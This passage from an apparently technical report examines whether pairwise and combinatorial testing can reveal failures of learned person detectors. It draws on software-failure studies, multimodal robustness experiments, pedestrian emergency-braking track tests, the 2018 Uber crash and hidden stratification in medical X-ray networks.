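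Even for ordinary software, then, the rule does not justify testing only pairs of conditions. Pairs account for 53 to 97 per cent of the failures in the table. Kuhn and Reilly report that on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, tests of all pairs found 88 per cent of one class of errors in the planning software but only half of the errors in its engine interface. Following NIST's advice and covering all four-way combinations in the factory hall would take at least 320 tests instead of 25.

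### Failures that nobody had found yet

Every percentage in the table is a share of the failures that people noticed and described well enough to classify. Each failure counts once, whether it happened daily or once in ten years. Kuhn and Reilly warn that bug reports do not record how much testing came before them, so the easy failures may have been found first. The NIST guide likewise suggests that as testing and use remove the simple failures, the remaining ones may take more conditions to trigger.

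In 2004 Kuhn and colleagues found little sign that products already on the market have more complicated failures than those still in development. Failures that needed at most two conditions made up 97 per cent of the medical device recalls, a larger share than in the browser, the server or the NASA system, all of which were still in development. Kuhn and colleagues ask for many more studies before anyone generalises.

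They also recall two famous failures that each needed only one condition. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of its predecessor, Ariane 4, and the network of the warship USS Yorktown crashed after someone entered a zero in a database field. Any test with such a value would have revealed the fault. But testers who combined every velocity in Ariane 4's range with every other setting, in pairs or in sixes, would have missed the rocket's fault because the velocity that triggered it was not on their list.

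Kuhn and Reilly state that combinatorial testing gives strong assurance only if each failure depends on few conditions and testers can list those conditions from the specification. They found the second requirement harder to meet. Nearly every condition in the browser reports was unique to one bug, so a tester would have needed a very long list to include them all.

### A faulty line of code and a fading score

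The NIST guide illustrates the rule with a short program that runs a faulty line when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A test with pressure 9 and volume 301 reaches that line whatever the other inputs are. If the line fails every time it runs, one such test is enough to reveal the fault.

Most branches in real code depend on few variables. Of the 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions the guide examined in five airborne systems, about 74 per cent contained one variable, 94 per cent at most two and 99 per cent at most four, although one contained 19. Failures in most of the collections above needed somewhat more conditions. Nesting may explain part of the difference, since a branch inside another needs the conditions of both.

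Software testers can also use the code to check their list. NIST shows that a covering test set must reach every branch of a program if the testers have divided the input values properly. If a branch remains unreached, the list needs revising.

A learned detector has no such structure. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* explains that conventional software has explicit control logic, while a neural network's decisions are implicit in a huge number of parameters. A two-megapixel colour image enters the detector as six million numbers, and the network applies essentially the same multiplications and additions to them every time. No line of code is specific to crouching workers, and a single picture exercises nearly all the code, so testers cannot find gaps in the list by looking for unreached branches.

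A detector can miss a person when several conditions each lower its confidence score a little. Suppose a worker standing in daylight scores 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and crouching, dim light and a fire suit each lower the score by 0.15. Any one of these conditions leaves 0.75 and any two leave 0.6, so the detector passes every pairwise test. All three together leave 0.45, and the detector misses the worker. If better training halves each loss to 0.075, it takes six such conditions to cause a miss. The detector has improved, but its remaining failures involve even larger combinations, which a pairwise test set does not cover.

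Losses in real networks do not add up this neatly, but the number of conditions needed to cause a miss still depends on the detector's margin and how much each condition reduces it. Neither gives a reason to expect that number to be two. Many misses surely do have only one or two causes, because a single condition, such as a box hiding most of the body, can be nearly enough to cause a miss.

The conditions also differ between the program and the network. Volumes of 301 and 900 both lead the program to the same faulty line, whereas two crouching workers can give the network very different images.

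### Predicting three changes from two

In the example with the scores, engineers could foresee the triple failure from the single tests if they recorded how far each condition lowers the score, instead of only whether the detector passed. *TestifAI* applies a similar idea to success rates. It takes a trained model and three artificial changes to its inputs, such as blur, contrast and zoom, each at a strength from 0 to 5. This gives $6^3 = 216$ settings, of which one leaves the inputs alone, 15 apply a single change, 75 combine two and 125 combine all three. The success rate of a setting is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right. *TestifAI* measures this rate for settings with up to two changes and predicts it for those with three.

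If changes act independently, their success rates multiply. With rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three single changes, the first two together should give 0.72 and all three 0.504. To find out whether this holds, the researchers compare the predicted rate $r_\sigma$ of each measured setting $\sigma$ with the rate $\hat r_\sigma$ observed on $N$ inputs:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{\sigma}\frac{(\hat r_\sigma-r_\sigma)^2}{r_\sigma(1-r_\sigma)/N}.$$

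Each term measures the gap between the predicted and measured rates relative to chance variation, and should be about 1 if the changes are independent. Suppose the predicted rate is 0.72 and the rate measured on 1,000 images is 0.66. The term is 17.9, far more than chance would plausibly produce, so the two changes interact. If all the pairs appear independent, the researchers consider the triple likely to be independent too and see no need to measure it.

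Our imaginary detector finds nearly everyone under each single condition and each pair, so the multiplied rates fit almost perfectly. They predict a rate close to 1 for all three conditions together, but the true rate is close to zero.

The test also becomes less useful as failures become rarer. Its approximation requires $N > 9\,r/(1-r)$ for success rates $r$ above one half. With 1,000 images it holds only up to a rate of about 99.1 per cent, and a rate of 99.99 per cent requires about 90,000 images. Mistakes on unchanged inputs cause a further difficulty. One of the five models the researchers tested, the object detector YOLOv11, got 82.2 per cent right on 1,000 unaltered driving images. Two harmless changes would leave it at 82.2 per cent, but multiplying the rates predicts 67.6, so the formula as stated would indicate an interaction between changes that have no effect.

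For their main results the researchers use a more flexible method, a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. They train it on the settings with up to two changes and use it to estimate the rest. They did this for models that recognise digits, everyday objects, traffic signs, objects in driving scenes and pairs of questions with the same meaning, and measured every setting to check the estimates. More than 90 per cent of the estimates were within 0.1 of the true success rate, although this includes the roughly 90 settings used in training. In their summary the researchers report an error below 7 per cent over whole groups of settings, but the error reached 0.109 in the hardest group, where all three changes had at least medium strength.

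This is a respectable result for finding weak regions. The method needs at least 58 per cent fewer model runs than testing everything, and it worked better with single and double changes than with the same number of randomly chosen settings. The researchers acknowledge that it may fail when three changes interact in ways that pairs do not reveal, and they recommend adding some three-change tests if engineers suspect such interactions.

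An error of 0.07 is very large for rare misses, and too large even for Pai's lenient requirement for the taxiing aircraft, a miss rate of 0.1 per image. If the method predicted 0.1 and the true rate were 0.17, the chance of seven or more misses in twelve images under Pai's formula would be about 0.0015 instead of 0.00005, which is seven times the permitted 0.0002. For the factory arm we calculated a limit of one missed encounter in twenty million, and we cannot use a prediction that is off by seven misses in a hundred to judge whether a detector is anywhere near that limit.

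The YOLOv11 benchmark is the closest this work comes to a person detector. The researchers shifted, enlarged and brightened driving images and increased their contrast, but they give only an overall success rate, with no separate figure for people. Digital edits of this kind also do not include a crouching posture or a fire suit.

### Four hundred joint changes per question

In *M$^3$-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested every combination on their list, so they could check what a smaller test set would have missed. They studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a typed question about a picture. They altered the pictures in five ways, including blur and JPEG compression, and the questions in five ways, including typing errors and stray spaces, each at four strengths. This gives 20 altered pictures and 20 altered wordings per question, which pair up into 400 joint tests. Four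 models answered 1,500 questions under all these conditions, for a total of 2.6 million answers.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, correctly answered "Black" to a question when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few confused characters. With both changes, it answered "Brown". The table gives the results for the two Qwen models, which have seven and eight billion parameters.

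| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed unchanged and in all 40 single-change tests | 540 | 658 |
| Share of these that failed at least one joint test | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Share of their joint tests that failed | 0.51% | 0.42% |
| Share still failing somewhere after passing the 25 strongest joint tests | 14.1% | 11.4% |

The average failure rate seems low, yet more than a quarter of the questions were vulnerable. Failures also clustered in certain questions. About a fifth of the questions failed at least twice, but fewer than 5 per cent would have done so if every joint test had carried the same independent risk.

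Testing only extremes can miss failures, as the strongest tests did here. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a heavily misspelt question may leave intact the one word whose misspelling confuses the model. The model can then fail on a milder version but pass on the stronger one. Similarly, a factory worker in near darkness may stand out against a lit doorway, while one in moderately dim light blends into the wall.

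They also compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. The figures are the shares of vulnerable questions that each way revealed.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering set | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from failures of the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Wan and Wang built their covering sets from four attributes: the type and strength of the picture change, and the type and strength of the wording change. They made 64 sets of 25 tests, and each set contained every pair of values. If one pair, such as blur with a typing error, had always made the model fail on a question, the failure would have appeared in every set. The least successful set missed 59 per cent of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 53 per cent for Qwen3-VL. For at least these shares, no pair was enough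 to cause the failure, which depended on three or four attributes.

That is well above the interaction numbers in most of the software records, but the number depends on both the model and how the testers wrote the list. If they had counted each altered picture and each altered wording as a single value, all these failures would be two-way.

The share of vulnerable questions also grew as the list got longer. With three types of picture change and three types of wording change instead of five of each, it averaged 16 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 15 per cent for Qwen3-VL. There is no evidence that it would have stopped growing at a sixth type.

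These failures were mostly real. When the researchers reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90 per cent recurred, while fewer than 1 per cent of matched successes turned into failures. They also reviewed 71 of the most doubtful failures by hand and upheld between 80 and 89 per cent, depending on how strictly they treated disputed answers. But the models are small, and larger ones may do better. Half of every joint change also consists of edits to a typed question, and a person detector has no equivalent input. The study supports the general point that a learned model can pass tests of all single changes or all pairs and still have many undiscovered failures, but its percentages do not carry over to factory cameras.

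The learned order, which drew on records of where earlier models failed, found more failures than any design based on the list alone, and the records helped even with a model that had contributed nothing to them. A manufacturer with misses from three previous detectors might therefore do well to start by testing the combinations of conditions in which those misses occurred. Collecting such records from scratch takes many model runs (Wan and Wang put the number at 327,000 to 420,000), but a company that has tested its earlier products thoroughly already has them.

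### One three-way miss in the factory hall

Suppose that the interaction rule applied to person detectors exactly as it did to NASA's data system. Pairwise tests would then reveal 93 per cent of the causes of misses. Even if engineers removed all of these, the remaining 7 per cent might include the combination of crouching, carrying a box and being lit from behind. If one encounter in 50 involves crouching, one in 20 a carried box and one in 10 backlight, and the three are independent, this combination occurs once in 10,000 encounters. With 20 encounters an hour in which detection matters, the detector would miss someone every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the highest failure rate that level d allows.

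Even if the rule held perfectly, the hall could still be unsafe, because the rule concerns the share of causes and not how often the remaining ones occur. The rule may also not hold for learned detectors. The reason it is plausible for code does not apply to them, and the study of visual question answering found many failures that no pair of conditions could explain. Pairwise testing can still find faults with few tests, but passing all 25 is not a good reason to expect the detector to cope with three conditions at once.

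Engineers can count how many conditions combine to cause a miss in their own detector instead of relying on the analogy with software. They can stage all 63 permitted combinations of conditions from the hall's short list, each with several workers. Whenever the detector misses someone, the testers can change one condition at a time back to normal until it finds the person again, which shows which conditions the miss required.

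## Experiments on pedestrian detection under varied conditions

Car-safety organisations already test detectors under combinations of conditions by driving cars at dressed mannequins on a rented track. They test whole cars with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, a system that uses cameras and often radar to look for people in the car's path, and brakes if the driver does not. The tests simulate roads at night rather than factory halls, but some of the mannequins are dressed as road workers in protective clothing.

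### Four outfits and three levels of light

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs from 2023 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed it. The researchers varied three attributes. The mannequin wore white clothes, black clothes, black clothes under a highly reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips at the joints and limbs. The lighting on the crosswalk averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux, the last of which is the level US highway authorities recommend. The mannequin started from the near or far side of the road.

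This gives 24 combinations, and the researchers tested all of them with low beams. They tested high beams only with black clothing and no street lighting. They ran each car up to three times per condition, stopping early if two runs in a row gave a clear result. For each run they calculated the percentage of its speed the car had lost before reaching the mannequin, where anything under 100 per cent means a collision.

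IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the averages for low beams, in per cent:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Strips on black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| | 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| | 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
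| | 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |

The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent. The third car, a Subaru Forester, hit it in one run out of 53.

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a mannequin with strips, under any of the lighting or from either side, although both slowed for plain black clothing under some of the lighting. Strips like these help human drivers, who quickly recognise a person from the way the joints move. Kidd and Spivey do not know why the cars failed, but they suggest that the systems may have detected separate segments instead of a whole human figure.

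Without the strips, the remaining 18 cells would still have formed a complete grid, with every combination of clothing, light and direction tested. The Mazda would have slowed by at least 30 per cent on average for every outfit and lighting level, and there would have been no sign that another outfit could make it fail completely. With the strips on the list, the full grid is hardly needed. Twelve tests are enough to cover every pair of values, and at least three of them would include the strips. Even one run with the strips would have revealed the problem, because it appeared under every condition tested.

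IIHS's regular ratings did not include this outfit. The dummies in its standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the night version. Kidd and Spivey worry that fixed specifications for test mannequins lead manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly. If so, a short list leaves some failures undiscovered and may also make results on the listed outfit a worse guide to the others, because manufacturers tune their products to it.

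Other failures in the table depend on two conditions together. At 10 lux, the Honda almost stopped for white clothes but barely slowed for black ones, and in the dark it did not slow for white clothes either. Someone who changed only the clothing in the dark, or only raised the lighting to 10 lux with black clothes, would have concluded that neither made much difference. The Mazda did better with the reflective jacket than with black clothing up to 10 lux but worse at 20 lux, so a tester who tried only one lighting level could have concluded either that the jacket helped or that it didn't.

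### Collisions are not the same as missed people

These tests measured braking, and a car can fail to brake even when its detector works. The software may have detected the person but calculated that a collision was unlikely, or its confidence may have been too low to trigger hard braking. The Mazda hit the mannequin in 88 per cent of runs but lost 41 per cent of its speed on average, so it clearly braked in many of the runs that ended in a collision, but too late or too weakly. A late detection can be as dangerous as none for the person on the crosswalk, but engineers need to know which happened to fix the system.

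The cars also completed only 53, 55 and 59 runs over 26 conditions, or just over two per condition. Kidd and Spivey published averages over both crossing directions, so most entries in the table rest on about four runs. A system that fails one time in ten would get through four runs without a collision about two times in three. Kidd and Spivey ran no statistical tests, and their averages cannot show whether it mattered which side the mannequin came from.

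The Subaru's only collision happened with the strips at 10 lux. According to IIHS's news release, the car lost more than 80 per cent of its speed in that run. But Kidd and Spivey report an average speed reduction of 98 per cent over all 53 runs, and since the car stopped completely in 52 of them, it can have lost at most about a fifth of its speed in the other. The figure in the news release is probably the average for that combination of clothing and light. The best car in the test therefore seems to have slowed only slightly for the mannequin in one run, with the outfit that the other two cars failed with.

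The collision percentages are a poor guide to how often these cars would hit people in traffic. In half of the combinations of clothing and lighting, the mannequin wore the jacket or the strips. The Honda never slowed for either, and few pedestrians dress like that. If the list had included more ordinary outfits, the Honda's 84 per cent would have been lower. Crash statistics come closer to measuring the rate in traffic. IIHS reports that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Those statistics revealed the problem with darkness, but they could not have identified reflective strips as a cause.

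### Vests, work trousers and school bags

Kidd and Spivey put their strips on black clothing, while road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. Their study left open whether cars respond better to real safety clothing.

*Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motorists' association AAA, tested a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road, by day and by night. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or an ANSI Class 3 outfit, a US category of high-visibility clothing. By day the cars avoided 95 per cent of collisions, and the outfit did not worsen their performance. At night the outfit's effect varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

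So a daylight test of safety clothing would have found no problem with these cars, and a night test might also have found none if it used a car that did better with the outfit. Averages also hide these differences between models. AAA found that avoidance at night improved from 0 per cent in a similar test in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2025, but it also describes detection and response as inconsistent between models. The fact sheet does not give the number of runs behind its percentages, so the 95 per cent could be based on very few collisions.

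ADAC, the German automobile club, used a test design that makes it easier to attribute failures to the clothing. ecomento's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) describes the club's night tests of six cars: a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra. The testers first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid a dummy without safety clothing. They used this speed as the baseline and then changed what the dummy wore.

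All six cars avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When the dummy wore the standard work clothing of construction workers, police and rescue services, nearly all of them either did not detect it or reacted far too late. All the cars detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when it had reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran out from behind a parked car.

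Each car had already handled the same scene with a plainly dressed dummy, so the change of outfit is the obvious explanation for the failures. A car at the limit of its ability might also fail a second attempt by chance, but then at least one of the six cars would probably have failed with the vest too, and none did. The child's clothing and school bag changed together, so either one, or only the combination, could be responsible for the failures with the child. Because the testers chose a separate speed for each car, the results cannot be used to rank the cars.

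The cause is again a guess. dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* quotes an ADAC spokesman who suspects reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers. This would fit the results for strips on the limbs in Kidd and Spivey's test, but not explain why their Honda also did not respond to the reflective jacket. ADAC believes the fault is mainly in the software that classifies road users, and less in the cameras and sensors.

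The difference between the vest and the work clothes is the most awkward of these results for anyone writing a list of conditions, because both would fall under "high-visibility clothing". A tester with that single value on the list could dress the dummy in a vest, record six successes and conclude that the system detects people in high-visibility clothing. The longer list for the factory hall has the same weakness. It includes a reflective vest but no trousers with strips, so all 25 pairwise tests could succeed without revealing the gap. Vehicle regulations don't close the gap either. Emergency braking for pedestrians has been compulsory for newly registered cars since July 2026, but dpa-AFX notes that the law does not require it to work in the scenario ADAC tested.

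The result may not transfer directly to a factory. Reflective strips send light back towards its source, so they look very bright to a camera mounted near a car's headlights. They would look much less bright to a ceiling camera in a hall with ordinary lamps. A driverless forklift with its own lights is much more like the car. In either case, it makes sense to test the clothing that workers actually wear, including trousers, with the lamps and cameras in their real positions.

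ADAC still advises pedestrians to wear reflective clothing because it judges that being visible to drivers far outweighs the risk of a driver-assistance system failing. This argument does not apply to machines without a driver.

### The car next to the pedestrian

Track tests are slow, and Kidd and Spivey's 167 runs covered only three attributes. A researcher can change many more in a simulator, including the colors of objects that would be impractical to repaint. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, rendered street scenes and passed them to SqueezeDet, a small neural network for detecting road users. They had trained it on real photographs and then on images from their own simulator.

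One comparison shows a pedestrian next to a car, with all positions and orientations fixed. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue, the network detected both the pedestrian and the car. When both were changed to white, it detected the pedestrian but missed the car. With white trousers and a different type of white car, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

The last two scenes show the same pedestrian in the same pose and clothing, with the same lighting and distance, but the detector finds the person in only one. A list that describes only the person therefore cannot tell the scenes apart. Tuncali and colleagues conclude that errors arise from combinations of properties and that no simple rule, such as "white cars are not detected", describes them. Their comparison does not separate all the causes. The car and the trousers changed colour together, so the scenes do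 not show whether white trousers alone would have hidden the person next to the second car. In the factory hall, the counterpart of the car would be the machine or pallet beside the worker, and the list has no attribute for it.

They also ran complete simulated drives in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They varied the car's speed and position in its lane, the pedestrian's speed, the model of the parked car, and the colours of that car and of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers. They gave full three-way coverage to the four attributes they thought most critical (the two speeds, the lane position and the model of the parked car) and pairwise coverage to the others, which took 195 simulations.

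The car hit something in 67 of these runs and failed to detect a visible obstacle within the permitted time in 65. The researchers also counted the runs in which a collision came shortly after the car had failed to detect a visible object or had misjudged its position. There were again 67, so apparently every collision followed soon after such an error. They point out that this suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the error caused the crash.

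A third of the runs ended in a collision, but this is not an estimate of risk, because the researchers chose the ranges to be difficult. At the top speed of 30 metres per second, the car was 42 metres away when the pedestrian stood directly in front of it, and hard braking from that speed takes more than 50 metres. Some of these collisions might have happened even with a perfect detector.

For each of the three requirements, the researchers then took simulations that had passed by a small margin and used a search program to vary the conditions further, for up to 300 extra runs. They found 5 more collisions, 8 more late detections and 12 more collisions after perception errors. Some tests in the covering set had therefore passed close to conditions under which the car failed. The search could find those conditions because the researchers had recorded the margin by which each run passed. A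 record of only passes and failures would not have shown which way to vary the conditions.

These experiments used rendered scenes, simplified controls and a small detector that is now old. The simulations show that a neighbouring object can affect whether a network detects a person, but a test with real images is needed to measure how often this happens with a current detector.

### Seven harmless edits

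Altering photographs is a middle option between staging a scene and rendering one. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues tested three networks from a public self-driving competition this way. These networks predict a steering angle from a camera image and do not detect people, so the experiment is evidence about the effects of combined image changes, but not about missed detections.

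The researchers edited 19 road images in seven ways, each with ten settings: blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting. For every image they kept only the settings that, applied alone, moved each network's steering angle by no more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to 2.5 degrees. On one image this left 28 of the 70 settings. They generated a pairwise test set for each image from the remaining settings, usually with about 120 tests.

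Changes that were harmless one at a time could cause large deviations when combined. On one image with 121 tests, a network called Autumn deviated by more than 0.1 in 29 tests and one called Chauffeur did so in 95. The third network, Rambo, was much steadier and showed no such deviation on 8 of the 19 images. As with the joint changes to pictures and questions, a network's results on single changes were a poor guide to its results on combinations.

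The researchers hypothesized that combinations of a few edits trigger most failures, and they regard the results as initial support. But each test can contain up to seven edits, and small shifts in the steering angle can add up, just as small losses of confidence can in a person detector. The pairwise sets exposed many deviations, but the experiment does not show how many edits it took to cause each one.

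Some deviations may also have been correct, because rotating or shifting a picture of the road may change the correct steering angle. The researchers acknowledge that they often cannot know the right answer. When they allowed deviations of up to 0.2, Rambo passed every test on 16 of the 19 images. Person detection is easier to judge, since a blurred or shifted picture of a worker still shows a worker, and the tester knows where the box should be.

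### Choosing pictures by risk

Most companies already have far more recorded images than they can inspect, so they may prefer to select the risky ones instead of making new ones. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) cites work by Bayzidi and colleagues (2022) on factors that limit pedestrian detectors, including distance, occlusion, crowds and poor visibility, and turns such factors into a procedure for selecting test images. Hüger reports that 98.5 per cent of the selected images revealed a relevant failure, compared with 34.0 per cent of randomly chosen ones.

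Hüger, who works at the automotive software company CARIAD, first asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, for conditions in which a pedestrian detector might fail. He then reduced its suggestions by hand to six slices that a simple program could recognise: night, people close to vehicles, small or distant people, motion blur, glare and crowds. He dropped another suggestion, people at crosswalks, because he could not identify such images reliably with simple signals.

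Each slice $i$ receives a weight $w_i$, which rises with the severity of a miss, the frequency of the condition and the danger that people will rely too much on the detector, and falls with the ease of detection. The priority of an image $x$ is

$$r(x)=\sum_{i} w_i\, z_i(x)+\lambda\,u(x),$$

where $z_i(x)$ is 1 if the image belongs to slice $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $u(x)$ is an optional term for other warning signs, such as uncertainty, with weight $\lambda$. An image with small people (0.15), a crowd (0.08) and people close to vehicles (0.23) scores 0.46. Hüger ranked 1,000 images from a public driving data set in this way, took the 200 with the highest scores, and compared them with 200 random images and 200 chosen by simple hand-written rules. The detector was YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a popular family.

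Most of the gap between the headline figures of 34.0 and 98.5 per cent arises because Hüger counted only the kind of image that the procedure was built to select. An image counts as a success only if the detector missed at least one person in it *and* the image belongs to at least one of the six slices. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belong to none, so a typical random sample could not have scored much above 37 per cent even if the detector had missed everybody. The 34.0 per cent is close to this limit. It implies that roughly nine out of ten of the sampled images that belonged to a slice contained a miss, and a random draw from the 366 images in the slices would probably have scored about 90 per cent.

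Misses were also very easy to find. The detector missed 95.5 per cent of the annotated people in the random sample and found only 100 of 1,892 in the sample chosen by hand-written rules. Strict scoring explains part of this, since a detected box counts only if it overlaps enough with the annotated one, but with nine or ten people per image, almost any choice of busy images will contain a miss. Hüger's experiment therefore gives little indication of how the procedure would perform where a company would need it most, with a good detector whose failures are rare and hard to find.

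Another weakness is that three of the slices (people close to vehicles, small people and crowds) rely on boxes the detector has already drawn. If the detector misses everybody in an image, these slices cannot apply, and the image scores zero unless it is also dark, blurred or full of glare. The images with the most complete failures can therefore rank at the bottom. Hüger acknowledges that the selection and evaluation are partly coupled, and he says his figures measure how productive the audit is and are not an unbiased estimate of the detector's robustness.

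Night had the second-highest weight, 0.19, but only two of the 1,000 images showed it. The procedure selected both, but two images are too few to support any conclusion about darkness. None of the three images with glare reached the top 200, because the many images with small people scored higher. Hüger had given glare and blur lower weights partly because they were rare in the collection. A test set designed to cover every listed condition would include both, however rare they were. He recommends reserving a quota for each slice in future, and his procedure already requires engineers to state which slices have too few images to support a claim.

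That statement can cover only the six slices on the list, and none of them concerns clothing. If the collection contained an image of a road worker in reflective strips, the image would belong to a slice only because of darkness, glare or blur, or because of the size and surroundings of the worker's box. A detector that behaved like the Honda and the Mazda might not produce that box.

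## Accidents and data searches that revealed unlisted factors

Kidd and Spivey could test reflective strips because someone had thought of putting them on a mannequin. Nobody can plan a test for a factor that nobody has listed, but it may still turn up later, after an accident or when researchers look for what a detector's mistakes have in common.

### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's records. The table simplifies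 the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the next lane |
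| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors had detected the woman from about 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. To predict where an object would go, it combined a typical goal for that class of object with the object's previous positions. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded those positions. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. As the woman walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

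When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

### The missing value and the other failures

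The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. In a table of conditions like the one for the factory hall, the row for the place of crossing would lack the value "away from a crosswalk".

The NTSB attributes both the wrong class and the wrong path to this gap, but its description of the software suggests that the gap better explains the wrong path. The software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, and if it had continuously classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross. The bicycle may have contributed to the wrong class, though one crash is not enough to establish this. If it did, a test with a midblock pedestrian and no bicycle might have passed.

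Other failures had nothing to do with any list of road users. Uber had designed the system to discard an object's history, suppress the brakes and not brake hard if doing so would only soften a collision. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, whose radar might have interfered with Uber's. When the British organisation Thatcham Research later staged the scene with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the employee looking at her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

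Uber's staff also knew about jaywalkers. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included dummies that crossed this way. The accident therefore suggests that a company can train its drivers for a situation and still leave it out of its software. It is only weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen the missing value.

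Uber's accident record contained no warning either. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents while its cars were driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37.

Uber later changed its software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to stop suppressing the brakes. In the company's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked in time. But the engineers already knew this case and had made several changes at once, so the result does not show which change mattered or how the car would handle another unlisted situation.

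The robot arm at Fraunhofer could fail in a similar way. If the detector labels a worker pushing a cart as a cart, the arm keeps moving, and the worker is in as much danger as if the detector had found nothing.

### Good averages that hid a failing group

Searching data can reveal a missing category before anyone gets hurt. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied networks that read X-rays. They use *hidden stratification* to mean that a data set contains unlabelled groups of cases on which a network may do much worse than its average suggests.

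One of the networks looked for collapsed lungs in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning it would rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it 87 per cent of the time. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the patients it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images, and the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

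The network's average looked good because 80 per cent of the patients with collapsed lungs already had drains. It did worst on untreated patients, whose condition is life-threatening. A person detector could come to depend on hard hats in the same way if nearly everyone in its training images wore one, and its average would then be a poor guide to how well it detects a visitor without a hat.

Another network found 98.1 per cent of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of the 81 that were cervical fractures. By these figures, cervical fractures accounted for about seven of the roughly twelve it missed, though they made up only an eighth of the cases.

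Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. In the first, experts write a fuller list in advance and label the test images by it, but the list still misses any group they don't think of, and a new treatment can make it obsolete. In the second, they study the mistakes, as the radiologist did. This needs no list, but someone has to notice the pattern, and rare groups are easy to overlook.

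The last option is to let a program sort the images. The researchers used a standard method to group images by the numbers the network computes from them internally, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the high-error group and 84 per cent of the low-error group, so anyone looking through the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The same method was almost useless on a collection of bone X-rays. The network had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but the share of images showing this disease differed by only four percentage points between the two groups.

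### How a program searches for failing slices

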